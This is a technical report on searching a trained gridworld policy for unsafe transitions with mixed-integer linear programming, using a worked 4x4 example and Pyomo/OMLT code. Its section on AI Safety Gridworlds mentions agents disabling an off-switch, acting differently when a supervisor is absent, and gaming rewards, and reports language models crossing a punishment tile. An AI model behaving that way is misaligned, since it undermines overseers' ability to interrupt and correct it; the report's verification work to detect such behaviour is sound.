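# Searching a trained gridworld policy for unsafe transitions with mathematical optimisation

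## What the search does and the parts it uses

In reinforcement learning, a software agent acts in an environment, receives a reward in the form of a score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Researchers often test such agents in a gridworld, a small simulated world of cells in which the agent moves one step at a time. After training, the search for unsafe transitions checks whether the agent makes a forbidden move in any state. A mathematical optimisation solver either finds such a state or proves that the model of the agent and its world contains none.

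Running test episodes is a narrower check, because the episodes pass only through the states that the agent happens to reach. A tester puts the agent at its start position, lets it act until the episode ends, and looks at what happened. This takes little compute and exercises the real program, but if the start is always the same and neither the agent nor the world involves chance, every episode is identical and repeating it adds nothing. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, point out that a policy shapes the distribution of states that it meets, and they hold that empirical testing alone cannot rule out failures under rare conditions. A bad decision in a state off the usual path does no harm until someone moves the start or a fault pushes the agent off course.

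### The agent and its network

A state is a full description of the gridworld at one moment. In the simplest case it is the agent's position, two whole numbers x and y. An action is a move open to the agent, and a transition is a state, the action taken in it and the resulting state. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, give the standard formal framework, the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for which state follows which action, and a reward function. A policy is a function from states to actions. Rewards shaped the policy during training, but they play no part in the search, which takes the trained policy as given.

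The safety specification is the written rule that defines which states or transitions are forbidden, for example "never step onto lava". An unsafe transition is one that breaks this rule. The action alone isn't enough to identify an unsafe transition, because moving right is harmless in most cells but puts the agent on lava when the next cell to the right contains it.

Each agent's policy is computed by a neural network, the policy network, which takes the state as input and gives each action a raw score called a logit. The greedy agent takes the action with the highest logit. Many policy networks end with softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. In *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) give an example in which logits of −1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of about 0.01, 0.27 and 0.72. Softmax keeps the logits in the same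 order, and they prove that any property that depends only on how the outputs compare can be checked on the logits directly. For the greedy agent, the search can therefore leave out softmax, which contains exponentials that a linear constraint cannot express. This does not work for an agent that draws its action at random from the probabilities, because every action has some chance of being taken.

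Each hidden neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. This is usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which outputs z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is on in the first case and off in the second. The exact search relies on the fact that once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function of the state.

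### A four-by-four example

The example that runs through all the later steps is small enough to check on paper. The grid is 4 by 4, with x and y each running from 0 to 3. The agent starts at (0,0), the goal is at (3,3), and there is lava at (3,0). The agent has two actions, right (x grows by 1) and up (y grows by 1), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Its network is hand-made rather than trained, with two hidden neurons and two outputs:

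- h1 = ReLU(x − y)
- h2 = ReLU(x − y − 1)
- logit(right) = 0.5 + 2·h2
- logit(up) = h1

Only the difference x − y enters the network, so seven cases cover all sixteen cells.

| x − y | Cells | h1 | h2 | logit(right) | logit(up) | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | (0,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | right |
| −2 | (0,2), (1,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | right |
| −1 | (0,1), (1,2), (2,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | right |
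| 0 | (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | right |
| 1 | (1,0), (2,1), (3,2) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | up |
| 2 | (2,0), (3,1) | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | right |
| 3 | (3,0) | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 | right |

The agent goes right when x − y is 0 or less, up when it is 1, and right when it is 2 or more. From (0,0) it alternates right and up, passing through (1,0), (1,1), (2,1), (2,2) and (3,2) to reach (3,3). This takes six steps, the fewest possible, so a tester watching this run would see no fault in the agent.

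The run visits seven of the sixteen cells, but not (2,0). At (2,0), x − y is 2, the logit for right is 2.5 and the logit for up is 2, so the agent moves right, into the lava at (3,0). Running more episodes from (0,0) would never reveal this. The policy is also flawed at (3,1), where the agent moves right, hits the wall, and stays there forever. A search for rule violations would miss this flaw if the rule mentions only lava.

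For a world of only sixteen cells, enumeration, which means running the network on every cell, is a better tool than the solver. This report uses such a small example so that readers can check all of the solver's answers against the table.

### From the question to an optimisation problem

A linear program is the problem of choosing values for a set of variables to maximise or minimise a linear objective, subject to constraints that are linear equations or inequalities. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the variables must be whole numbers. Here x and y are whole numbers because the agent always stands in a single cell, and each ReLU has a variable that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

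The question about forbidden moves then becomes a list of constraints. The state must lie in the grid, the neuron values must be those the network computes from that state, and the action must be the one with the highest logit. The next state must follow from the rules of the world. The last constraint negates the safety specification, so the transition must be unsafe. Any assignment of numbers that satisfies every constraint describes a real failure of the modelled agent. A search like this doesn't need an objective to optimise, and Lomuscio and Maganti (2017) at first set theirs to zero in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*.

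If such an assignment exists, the problem is feasible, and the values of x and y in it are a counterexample, a state in which the agent breaks the rule. If none exists, the problem is infeasible. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) applies the same reasoning to image classifiers. A network is robust around an image exactly when the search for a harmful change to that image is infeasible. For one classifier of handwritten digits, and for changes of at most 0.1 to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake found a harmful change for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none exists for the rest. Attacks by trial and error could have found the harmful changes but could not have proved that the other images have none.

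Many tools report "SAT" (satisfiable) or "UNSAT" instead of feasible or infeasible, but the meaning of these terms varies between papers. In *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018), SAT means that the system can reach the state in question, which is a violation if that state is forbidden. Mazouni and colleagues use SAT for a policy that always meets its specification and UNSAT for one with a counterexample. With the constraints set up as above, feasible always means that the solver has found a violation.

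Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, make two observations that help in reading the solver's verdicts. One concerns what is unknown. In the search the weights are constants and the input is the variable, so weight times input is linear. In training the weights are unknown as well, the model multiplies variables by each other, and the linear form breaks down. The method therefore suits inspection of a finished network and is no use for producing one. Their other observation is that fixing the input fixes every other value in the network, apart from the on-or-off variable of a neuron whose weighted input is exactly zero, where either setting gives the same output. Any allowed input thus extends to a full solution, and a correct model of the network alone can never be infeasible. When the gridworld search does come back infeasible, the cause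 lies in the conditions around the network: no state in the grid leads this network to a forbidden move. (Or somebody has made a mistake in the constraints, which is a live possibility and the reason for checking even a reassuring answer.)

MILP solvers use branch and bound. The solver starts from a relaxation, an easier problem in which the whole-number variables may take fractional values. The relaxation is a linear program, which solvers handle quickly. If the relaxation has no solution, neither does the original problem. If it has a solution in which all those variables are whole numbers, the solver has an answer. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches, one with the variable at or below the next lower whole number and the other with it at or above the next higher one. For a ReLU's variable, the neuron is off in one branch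 and on in the other. The solver then treats each branch in the same way and discards those that cannot contain a solution. Tjeng and colleagues describe the work as solving one linear program for every node of the search tree that the solver explores.

The example has two neurons, so there are at most four on-off patterns. No state has h1 off and h2 on, because x − y would have to be both at most 0 and at least 1. Suppose the solver looks for a step into the lava from outside. The only such step is a move right from (2,0), where x − y is 2. The branch with h2 off requires x − y to be at most 1, so the solver discards it. In the branch with h2 on, h1 is 2 and h2 is 1, the policy moves right, and every constraint holds. The problem is therefore feasible, with (2,0) as the counterexample. Each additional ReLU doubles the number of possible patterns, which limits how far the method scales.

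Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier complete if it can settle every question given enough time. An incomplete verifier works with a larger and simpler region that encloses everything the network can output, which is faster but leaves some questions open. Branch and bound on an exact model is complete in this sense. However, if the solver hits its time limit before it finds a counterexample or exhausts the branches, the result is inconclusive and does not mean "infeasible".

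### Where the method comes from

Several groups wrote ReLU networks as MILPs in 2017, including the four whose papers from that year appear above. Fischetti and Jo said they did not claim the model itself as new, having learned that others had proposed a similar one to count a network's linear regions. Akintunde and colleagues later judged that the early tools were developed in parallel, with no contact between the groups.

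Much of this work dealt with images of digits, but it included agents from the start. Cheng and colleagues studied a simulated agent that earns reward for eating apples and loses it for eating poison, and a controller for lane changes on a simulated highway. Lomuscio and Maganti examined a network trained by reinforcement learning to balance a pole on a cart. They used a solver to search a range of states with the pole leaning right for any where the network's score for pushing right did not exceed its score for pushing left by at least 100. The solver found none. These analyses all cover single decisions by the network and do not model how a decision affects the world.

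In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues added constraints for the environment to those for the network, so that the solver could account for where an action leads, over one step or several. Like the agent in the four-by-four grid, their agents have no memory and see the full state. One experiment tested whether a pendulum that leans left and is already turning further left can exceed a set leftward speed after the controller's next action. Their tool, NSVerify, returned a state in which it does, because the controller pushes slightly the wrong way. The mirror-image problem, with the pendulum leaning right, had no solution. They suggested that the training data or the training algorithm might have caused the controller's asymmetry.

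OMLT, the Optimization and Machine Learning Toolkit, followed in 2022 and reduced the translation from network to constraints to a few lines of code. The encoding itself has changed little. The big-M encoding states a ReLU exactly with linear inequalities, one 0-1 variable and known bounds on the neuron's input, and *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) still describes it as the most widely used in the literature.

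The gridworld search combines these established parts, which the literature tends to treat separately. In a 2024 talk, *Optimal decision-making with trained NN embedded*, Zhang, Campos and colleagues listed NSVerify among tools for neural network verification and OMLT among tools for optimisation over machine-learning models. Marzari and colleagues' table of verification methods for reinforcement learning includes neither OMLT nor Pyomo. Published results support each part, but a user who combines them should check that they work together correctly. A good way to do this is to test them on a hand-made example with a known answer.

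### The software

The search uses ONNX, Pyomo, OMLT and a solver. ONNX is a file format for trained networks. A policy trained in PyTorch, Keras or TensorFlow can be saved as an ONNX file, and the later tools work the same way whichever library it came from. Pyomo is a modelling language inside Python, in which the user states the optimisation problem: the variables, the constraints and the objective. OMLT reads the network from the ONNX file and writes the corresponding variables and constraints into the Pyomo model. Ceccon, Jalving and colleagues (2022), in *OMLT*, describe doing this by hand as tedious and error-prone. The solver is a separate program that runs branch and bound on the finished problem. Zhang and colleagues list four solvers that suit OMLT's mixed-integer linear encodings of ReLU networks: CBC, which is open source, and the proprietary Gurobi, CPLEX and Xpress. Pyomo handles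 the connection to the solver, so the user can change solvers without rewriting the model.

OMLT puts the network into a Pyomo block, a self-contained part of a larger model whose inputs and outputs the user connects to the rest. This is the main reason to use these tools for a gridworld. The question about lava involves walls, moves and a forbidden cell as well as the network, and the user can write these as further Pyomo constraints beside the block. Specialised verifiers are faster for questions about a network's outputs alone, and Ceccon and colleagues concede that such verifiers would deal effectively with OMLT's own digit-recognition examples.

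For the four-by-four agent, the ONNX file holds the weights behind h1, h2 and the two logits, which OMLT can turn into constraints automatically. The file doesn't contain the rules of the gridworld, so the user has to write down that the grid ends at 3, that a bump leaves the agent in place and that (3,0) is lava.

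## Describing the gridworld and its unsafe transitions as constraints

The user writes everything outside the network by hand: which states exist, what each action does to them, and what counts as unsafe. Most of this can be expressed in more than one way. The state variables come first because they determine how awkward the rest is to write.

### State variables

The four-by-four example describes the state by the coordinates x and y. *Neural Action Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent and Hoffmann, 2024) does the same for planning problems such as sliding-tile puzzles, using whole-number variables with lower and upper bounds. The alternative is one 0-1 variable per cell, which is 1 if the agent is there and 0 otherwise. *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) uses this encoding for a three-by-three version of FrozenLake,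 a gridworld in which the agent crosses ice and must avoid the holes. The state is a list of nine entries with a single 1, and the action is a list of four entries.

Using coordinates takes far fewer variables than using one per cell, and it makes moves simple, since going right adds 1 to x. But it makes single cells harder to exclude, because a linear inequality in x and y cuts the grid along a straight line. Such a cut can remove a corner but not a cell that has neighbours on both sides. The constraint x − y ≤ 2 keeps the agent out of (3,0) alone, because no other cell has a difference of 3. No set of linear inequalities in x and y removes (2,0) while keeping (1,0) and (3,0), because (2,0) is their midpoint. Excluding it requires extra 0-1 variables to express "x is at most 1, or x is at least 3, or y is at least 1". With one variable p(i,j) for each cell (i,j), the constraint is p(2,0)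 = 0.

Linear constraints can also link the two descriptions. If exactly one p is 1, then x is the sum of i·p(i,j) over all cells and y is the sum of j·p(i,j). The rules of the world can then use the cell variables p, while a network trained on coordinates still receives x and y.

### What the network receives

The network must receive the same inputs as in training, in the same order and on the same scale. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the step from objects in the problem to the network's input vector an embedding, and lists input normalisation as an example. If the training code divided both coordinates by 3, the optimisation model must pass x/3 and y/3 to the network, or the results will describe a different agent from the one that was trained.

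Many agents receive more than coordinates as input. One format is a stack of planes, each a grid of 0s and 1s showing where one kind of object is. The agent's plane consists of the p variables, and the planes for walls and lava are constants.

Another format is a board of object codes, a single grid in which each cell holds a number for whatever is there. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses such boards in a suite of small DeepMind environments, each at most 10 by 10 cells, that show different ways an agent can behave unsafely. The agents trained in the paper had two hidden layers of 100 nodes. Suppose the codes are 0 for an empty cell, 1 for the agent, 2 for lava and 3 for the goal. In the running example, the entry is then p(i,j) for an empty cell, 2 − p(3,0) for the lava cell and 3 − 2·p(3,3) for the goal. A cell with background code g has the entry g + (1 −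 g)·p(i,j), which is linear because g is a constant. The formula assumes that the agent's symbol covers whatever lies beneath it, which is worth checking in the simulator.

The observation can include earlier boards as well as the current one. For one of their two training algorithms, Leike and colleagues stacked two successive transitions together. If a network takes the previous board as an input, the agent's previous position becomes part of the state, and the model needs constraints ensuring that the agent could have reached its current position from there in one step. Otherwise the solver can return a history in which the agent jumped across the grid.

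An observation can also misrepresent the state. In the suite's tomato-watering environment, an agent that walks into a bucket sees every tomato plant as watered, whatever the plants' real condition. A model of that environment needs separate variables for the plants' real condition and their displayed condition. The safety specification should use the real condition, while the network receives the displayed one.

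### Legal states

The solver may pick any state that the constraints allow. For a single agent, the p variables must sum to 1, and p is 0 in every wall cell. If there is a box, it has its own 0-1 variables b(i,j), which also sum to 1. The constraint p(i,j) + b(i,j) ≤ 1 keeps the agent and the box out of the same cell.

If the user leaves out one of these constraints, the solver may return an impossible state, such as an agent inside a wall, which the user can easily spot. A constraint that is too strict is worse, because it can exclude a real violation and make the problem infeasible, which looks like a proof of safety.

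The constraints must also exclude states in which the episode has ended, because the agent makes no decision there. Vinzent and Hoffmann attach the condition "the goal has not been reached" to every action, so that their search ignores violations that could only happen after the end of a run. The lava cell at (3,0) must be excluded too. The network would pick right there, and the agent would hit the wall and stay at (3,0). A search for transitions that end in (3,0) could therefore return the lava cell as its own predecessor. Adding x − y ≤ 2 for the current state prevents this, and adding x + y ≤ 5 excludes the goal at (3,3).

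These constraints still allow cells that the agent never visits when it starts at (0,0), such as (2,0). Restricting the search to states the agent can reach requires constraints that cover several time steps.

### Moves and walls

Let r and u be 0-1 variables for the actions right and up, with r + u = 1. The constraints for the network decide which of them is 1. Let p′ stand for the cell variables after the move. The rule "if the agent is at (2,0) and goes right, it is next at (3,0)" becomes

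p′(3,0) ≥ p(2,0) + r − 1.

When both conditions hold, the right-hand side is 1 and forces p′(3,0) to be 1. Otherwise it is 0 or −1 and the inequality has no effect. The model needs one such inequality for each pair of cell and action, which makes 32 for the running example and 400 for a 10 by 10 grid with four actions. The p′ variables must also sum to 1, so that the agent cannot be in two cells at once. They don't have to be declared as integers, because the current cell and action already determine their values.

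Walls need nothing extra in this form. In Leike and colleagues' environments, an agent that moves towards a wall stays where it is, so the destination of right from (3,1) is (3,1) itself, and the user writes that cell on the left-hand side. If the agent is the only thing that moves, a short script can place it in every cell of the simulator, try every action and record the destination. Generating the constraints from the simulator is safer than retyping its rules.

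Coordinates need a little more work, because right means one thing in the middle of the grid and another at the edge. Vinzent and Hoffmann handle such cases by giving an action several versions. Each version has a guard, which is a list of linear conditions under which it applies, and a linear update of the state. Right has one version for x ≤ 2, which adds 1 to x, and another for x = 3, which leaves x alone. A 0-1 variable e, for "at the east edge", selects between them:

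- 3e ≤ x ≤ 2 + e
- m ≤ r, m ≤ 1 − e, m ≥ r − e
- x′ = x + m

The first line makes e equal to 1 exactly when x is 3. The second makes m equal to 1 exactly when the agent goes right and is not at the edge. Matching constraints apply to y.

The user can often write indicator constraints instead of working out these inequalities. An indicator constraint has the form "if this 0-1 variable is 1, then this linear constraint holds". Akintunde and colleagues report that all major commercial MILP solvers accept indicator constraints.

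It's easy to make a mistake when combining such rules. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) verifies a decision-tree policy for a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle must catch a bouncing ball. It divides the states into regions and gives each a rule of the form "if the state is in this region, the next state is this linear function of it". All the rules must hold at once, but the paper's formula joins them with "or". This is presumably a slip, because read literally the formula allows any next state. The current state is always outside at least one region, and that region's rule is then true whatever the next state is.

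Some simulators don't let the agent choose a blocked move. The agent then takes the available action with the highest logit, and the model must encode this rule. Vinzent and Hoffmann require every other action either to have a lower logit than the chosen one or to be unavailable in the current state. Filtering out unavailable actions can change whether a policy counts as safe. In their setting, a policy that picks an unavailable action halts, so without the filter it may count as safe only because it got stuck. One of their policies for the 8-puzzle, a small sliding-tile puzzle, was safe without the filter and unsafe with it.

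Random transitions can be encoded in the same way. In Akintunde and colleagues' FrozenLake, the ice is slippery, so the agent may move in the chosen direction or in either perpendicular direction. The user can add a 0-1 variable for each of the three outcomes, require that the variables sum to 1, and make each transition rule also depend on one of them. The solver can select any of the three, so it finds a violation if any outcome causes one, but the result doesn't show how likely that outcome is.

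### Boxes and other moving objects

In the box-pushing environment of Leike and colleagues, an agent that moves onto the box pushes it one cell further in the same direction if that cell is empty. Otherwise the move fails, as if the box were a wall. Suppose the agent is at (0,1), the box is at (1,1), and (2,1) is free. A push to the right then takes two inequalities:

- p′(1,1) ≥ p(0,1) + b(1,1) + r − 2
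- b′(2,1) ≥ p(0,1) + b(1,1) + r − 2

We now subtract 2 because three conditions must hold. If (2,1) is a wall, the left-hand sides become p′(0,1) and b′(1,1), since nothing moves. The ordinary rule for walking from (0,1) to (1,1) must also switch off when the box is in the way, so we subtract b(1,1) from its right-hand side.

The user must also state that a box stays where it is unless the agent pushes it. When the agent is at (0,1) and goes right, this means b′(f) ≥ p(0,1) + b(f) + r − 2 for every cell f other than (1,1). People rarely think of this rule because simulators don't need code for it. Without it, the solver can move the box into a corner while the agent is at the other end of the grid, and then report a violation.

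An object that moves along a fixed route, such as a patrolling guard, is easier to describe. If g marks the guard's cell before a step and g′ marks it after, then g′ at each cell of the route equals g at the cell before it. If the guard and the agent swap cells, they never share a cell, so a rule that forbids sharing a cell will miss the swap. The simulator's code determines whether a swap counts as a collision.

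### Kinds of safety specification

The simplest specification is a list of forbidden states. With one variable per cell, a transition enters a forbidden cell when the p′ variables of the forbidden cells sum to 1. In the running example, this means p′(3,0) = 1.

A specification can also forbid an action in certain states, regardless of what follows. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot that must never choose forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. An older example is a rule for ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. As Cordeiro and colleagues describe it, the network must not advise that the way is clear if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking such a rule requires no transition constraints, and a specialised network verifier can do it. However, someone must first work out by hand which actions are dangerous in which states,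 and that list goes out of date when the lava moves.

In either case the model contains the negation of the rule, and the two are easy to mix up. Marzari and colleagues define the output set as the unsafe outputs, but the formula in their robot example, which requires left or right to score higher than forward, describes the safe ones. Negation also turns "and" into "or". If the agent must avoid both lava and a button, a violation is a step onto either one. The user can add a 0-1 variable to choose between them, or run two searches.

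Irreversible changes are harder to express. Whether a box could ever return to its starting position depends on every move the agent might make later, and constraints on one transition cannot express that. The usual solution is to identify in advance the positions from which a box cannot return. For example, a box in a corner has walls on two adjacent sides, so the agent cannot push it out. A transition is then a violation if the box is not in a corner before it and is in one after it.

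In *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) call a state safe if some policy could avoid every forbidden state from there on, whatever the random outcomes. A fault is a decision the policy makes in a safe state that can lead to an unsafe one. A bug is any state from which the policy may reach a forbidden state although another policy would have avoided it. If a car accelerates towards a wall, the state 27 steps earlier, in which it turned a corner, is also a bug, even if the turn itself was fine. The fault is the decision that made the crash unavoidable.

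To search for faults, the user first computes the set of lost states, from which no policy can guarantee safety. The user starts with the forbidden states, adds every state in which each available action can lead into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. A fault is then a transition under the policy from a state outside the set to a state inside it. This is a linear condition on p and p′.

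In the running example only (3,0) is lost, so a fault and a step into lava are the same thing. Put a second lava cell at (2,1) and they come apart. From (2,0), right now leads to lava and so does up, which makes (2,0) a lost state. The policy steps into lava from (2,0) and also from (1,1), where it picks right. A search for steps into lava could return either, but at (2,0) no choice would have helped. At (1,1) the agent could have gone up to (1,2), so only the decision at (1,1) is a fault. The reverse also happens: a policy that went right at (1,0) would commit a fault without touching lava, because it would enter (2,0). (This policy goes up there.)

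### AI Safety Gridworlds as constraints

Leike and colleagues gave every environment in their suite two scores. The agent observes the reward, typically 50 points for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The performance function measures what the designers actually want. It is hidden only from the agent, so a tester can read it in the code and use it to write constraints.

The performance function measures progress towards the goal as well as safety, so it is not a safety specification. Leike and colleagues note that an agent that stays safe by doing nothing can score lower than one that reaches the goal unsafely. *AI Safety Gridworlds* calls environments where the reward and performance functions differ specification problems. In these, the difference often isolates the safety part. In the box environment, for example, it is a penalty of 10 for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against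 a continuous wall. In robustness problems, such as the water and lava environments, the two functions are identical, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the safety part.

| Environment | Violation in one transition | Decision needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Island navigation | the agent enters water | how wide a margin to keep, if any |
| Lava world | the agent enters lava | which layouts to search |
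| Box pushing | the box enters a corner | whether a box against a wall also counts |
| Off-switch | the agent steps on the button that disables interruption | whether avoiding the button is enough |
| Absent supervisor | the agent steps on the punishment tile | whether the rule is about the tile or about changed behaviour |
| Boat race | none that fits well | how much progress to demand, and over how many steps |

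Island navigation is the easiest to translate into constraints. The environment supplies the agent's distance to the nearest water, in horizontal and vertical steps, and this distance must stay above zero. The distance is not linear in x and y, but each cell's distance is fixed, so the sum of distance times p′ over all cells is linear in p′. A transition is a violation if it makes this sum 0. To forbid cells next to the water as well, the user searches for transitions that make the sum at most 1.

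A short path to the goal pushes the box down into a corner, while a detour pushes it to the right. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a reward of 45 and a performance of 35 for the short path, and 43 on both for the detour. An agent trained on the reward gains two points by making the irreversible push, so this is a sensible transition to search for. A box against a wall is a less clear case because it can still slide along the wall but cannot leave it. The smaller penalty for this reflects the designers' judgement of how bad it is.

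In the lava world, the agent trains with a bridge across a lake of lava, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. Each layout is a separate set of constants, so the simplest approach is to run one search per layout, changing the lava cells in the transition rules, the specification and the network's input board. This covers only the layouts that someone thought to include. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the suite to text and tested four language models on it. They found this environment the hardest of the robustness problems, with average scores between about −55 and −7 out of a possible 40 or so.

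The absent supervisor environment requires the most thought because its safety requirement can be read in two ways. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on a tile on the short route to the goal if a supervisor is present, and nothing otherwise. It can see whether the supervisor is there, and the designers want it to take the long route either way. This can mean "never step on the tile", which is a forbidden state, or "never act differently when unobserved", which compares two decisions. The second version needs two copies of the network in the model, with the same position but different values for the supervisor, and a constraint that their actions differ. A Pyomo model can hold both copies, whereas VNN-LIB, the standard query language for network verifiers, can refer to only one network at a time, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out.

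An agent can break the first version of the rule while acting consistently with the second. All four of Çağatan and Zhao's language models did so, preferring the short route across the tile whether or not the supervisor was there.

The off-switch environment has a similar gap. A tile in a corridor stops the agent half the time, and a button elsewhere disables the tile. A constraint can forbid the agent from stepping on the button, but the designers want the broader property that the agent neither seeks nor avoids interruption. In the boat race, the agent is supposed to sail clockwise around a track but can collect reward by stepping back and forth on one tile. Forbidding every anticlockwise step would catch this, but it would also forbid a harmless correction. The designers care about the number of laps in an episode, which cannot be determined from a single transition.

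### Two searches on paper

In the four-by-four grid with lava at (3,0), only two moves satisfy x′ = 3 and y′ = 0: right from (2,0), and right from (3,0) into the wall. The constraint on the current state excludes the second, so one candidate is left before the network is considered. That candidate is a real violation because the network picks right at (2,0).

Moving the lava to (2,0) does not change this network's choices, because the network receives only coordinates. The only way into (2,0) is to move right from (1,0), where the logits are 0.5 for right and 1 for up. The agent goes up, so the correct result is infeasible.

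Suppose the user forgets to declare x and y as whole numbers. If the specification requires exactly x′ = 2 and y′ = 0, the omission does no harm, because (1,0) is still the only predecessor. But a user who thinks of lava as an area may describe the cell as a square, with x′ between 1.5 and 2.5 and y′ between −0.5 and 0.5. The solver may then return the state (0.8, 0.4). There x − y is 0.4, so h1 is 0.4 and h2 is 0. The logits are 0.5 for right and 0.4 for up, so the network picks right and the agent lands at (1.8, 0.4), inside the square. Every constraint holds, but the agent can never stand at (0.8, 0.4), and in the nearest real cell, (1,0), it goes up.

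Cordeiro and colleagues include the general problem in what they call the embedding gap. If a yes-or-no input is encoded as 0 or 1, many users let it take any value in between, because restricting it to two values makes verification take more computation. The verifier can then return a value such as 0.97, which has no meaning in the original problem.

Letting whole-number variables take fractional values produces false alarms, but it cannot make the search miss a violation, because the larger set of states still contains all the real ones. Vinzent and Hoffmann therefore allow fractional values in quick approximate checks, inside a procedure that remains exact overall. Pyomo treats variables as continuous by default, so a user who wants a counterexample from a single search has to declare these variables as integers.

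## Exporting the policy and encoding its ReLU layers

The constraints so far describe the world, but they restrict the agent's action only by r + u = 1, so the solver can pick either action in any cell. To limit the solver to the actions the trained policy would take, the user exports the network to an ONNX file, and OMLT turns the weights in the file into constraints.

### Preparing the network

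A saved policy usually contains parts that the search doesn't need. Many agents have one output that scores the actions and another that estimates future reward, and the second is needed only during training. The user exports the path from the observation to the action scores and drops the rest, including softmax and any code that samples an action.

Networks trained by Q-learning output action values instead of logits. Each value estimates the total reward that would follow an action, and the greedy agent again picks the action with the highest value. Some of these networks compute each action value by adding a number for the state to a number for the action. The state's number is the same for every action, so it cannot change which action has the highest value, and the user can leave it out too.

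The exported network must keep the input normalisation, but it can be built into the first layer. Suppose the training code subtracts a mean m from x and divides the result by a spread s. A neuron with weight w and constant b then computes w·(x − m)/s + b, which equals (w/s)·x + (b − w·m/s). Replacing w by w/s and b by b − w·m/s gives a network that takes the raw coordinate and produces the same output. If the four-by-four agent had trained on x/3 and y/3, its first-layer weights would be 3 and −3, and this step would change them to 1 and −1. Some training libraries update m and s during training and save them separately from the network, in which case the user needs the final values.

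### From the ONNX file to a Pyomo block

Ceccon and colleagues list OMLT 1.2.2 as the current version on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. Reading ONNX files requires the separate onnx package, according to OMLT's *Installation* guide. The sketch below builds the four-by-four agent in PyTorch, exports it and attaches it to a Pyomo model.

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
import pyomo.environ as pyo
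from omlt import OmltBlock
from omlt.io.onnx import (write_onnx_model_with_bounds,
                          load_onnx_neural_network_with_bounds)
from omlt.neuralnet.nn_formulation import ReluBigMFormulation

# inputs: x, y     outputs: logit(right), logit(up)
net = nn.Sequential(nn.Linear(2, 2), nn.ReLU(), nn.Linear(2, 2))
with torch.no_grad():
    net[0].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[1., -1.], [1., -1.]]))
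    net[0].bias.copy_(torch.tensor([0., -1.]))
    net[2].weight.copy_(torch.tensor([[0., 2.], [1., 0.]]))
    net[2].bias.copy_(torch.tensor([0.5, 0.]))

torch.onnx.export(net, torch.zeros(2, 2), "policy.onnx",
                  input_names=["state"],
                  dynamic_axes={"state": {0: "batch"}})
write_onnx_model_with_bounds("policy.onnx",
                             input_bounds=[(0, 3), (0, 3)])

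definition = load_onnx_neural_network_with_bounds("policy.onnx")

m = pyo.ConcreteModel()
m.x = pyo.Var(within=pyo.Integers, bounds=(0, 3))
m.y = pyo.Var(within=pyo.Integers, bounds=(0, 3))
m.policy = OmltBlock()
m.policy.build_formulation(ReluBigMFormulation(definition))
m.link_x = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.policy.inputs[0] == m.x)
m.link_y = pyo.Constraint(expr=m.policy.inputs[1] == m.y)
```

The export call uses two dummy states as sample input and marks the first dimension, the number of states, as variable. OMLT's ONNX reader skips a dimension of unknown size, so the network's inputs get the plain indices 0 and 1. The export call's arguments differ between PyTorch versions, so the line may need adjusting.

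The big-M encoding needs bounds on the inputs, which an exported ONNX file may not contain. OMLT therefore writes them to a second file, here policy.onnx.bounds.json, which must stay in the same directory as the ONNX file. If the bounds file is missing, the loader continues without bounds and gives no warning.

Loading produces a NetworkDefinition, OMLT's internal description of the layers, which contains no constraints yet. OMLT's *Neural Network Formulations* lists ReluBigMFormulation, ReluPartitionFormulation and ReluComplementarityFormulation for ReLU networks. All three start from this same object, so switching between them means changing one class name. Calling build_formulation then adds the variables and constraints to the block.

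The last two lines tie the block's inputs to the agent's position. Without them, the solver can put the agent in one cell and feed the network the coordinates of another. A network that receives a board of object codes needs one such link per cell, for example inputs[k] == 2 − p(3,0) for the lava cell, in the order in which the training code flattened the board. The constraints that set r and u can now use the two logits, m.policy.outputs[0] and m.policy.outputs[1].

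A user who doesn't want to edit the weights can give OMLT a scaling object with the offset and factor for each input. The function load_onnx_neural_network accepts a scaling object, but the version that reads the bounds file does not. OMLT's *File IO* documentation explains, for Keras networks, that the bounds then apply to the scaled inputs that enter the network. For example, coordinates from 0 to 3 that the model divides by 3 need bounds of 0 and 1. For more complete examples, OMLT's *Jupyter Notebooks* page lists import_network.ipynb, which imports PyTorch networks and takes variable bounds from data.

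### Supported layers and activations

OMLT's *Layer and Activation Functions* gives constraints for dense layers (in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer), two-dimensional convolutional layers, max pooling layers and graph neural network layers. It also covers linear, ReLU, sigmoid, softplus and tanh activations.

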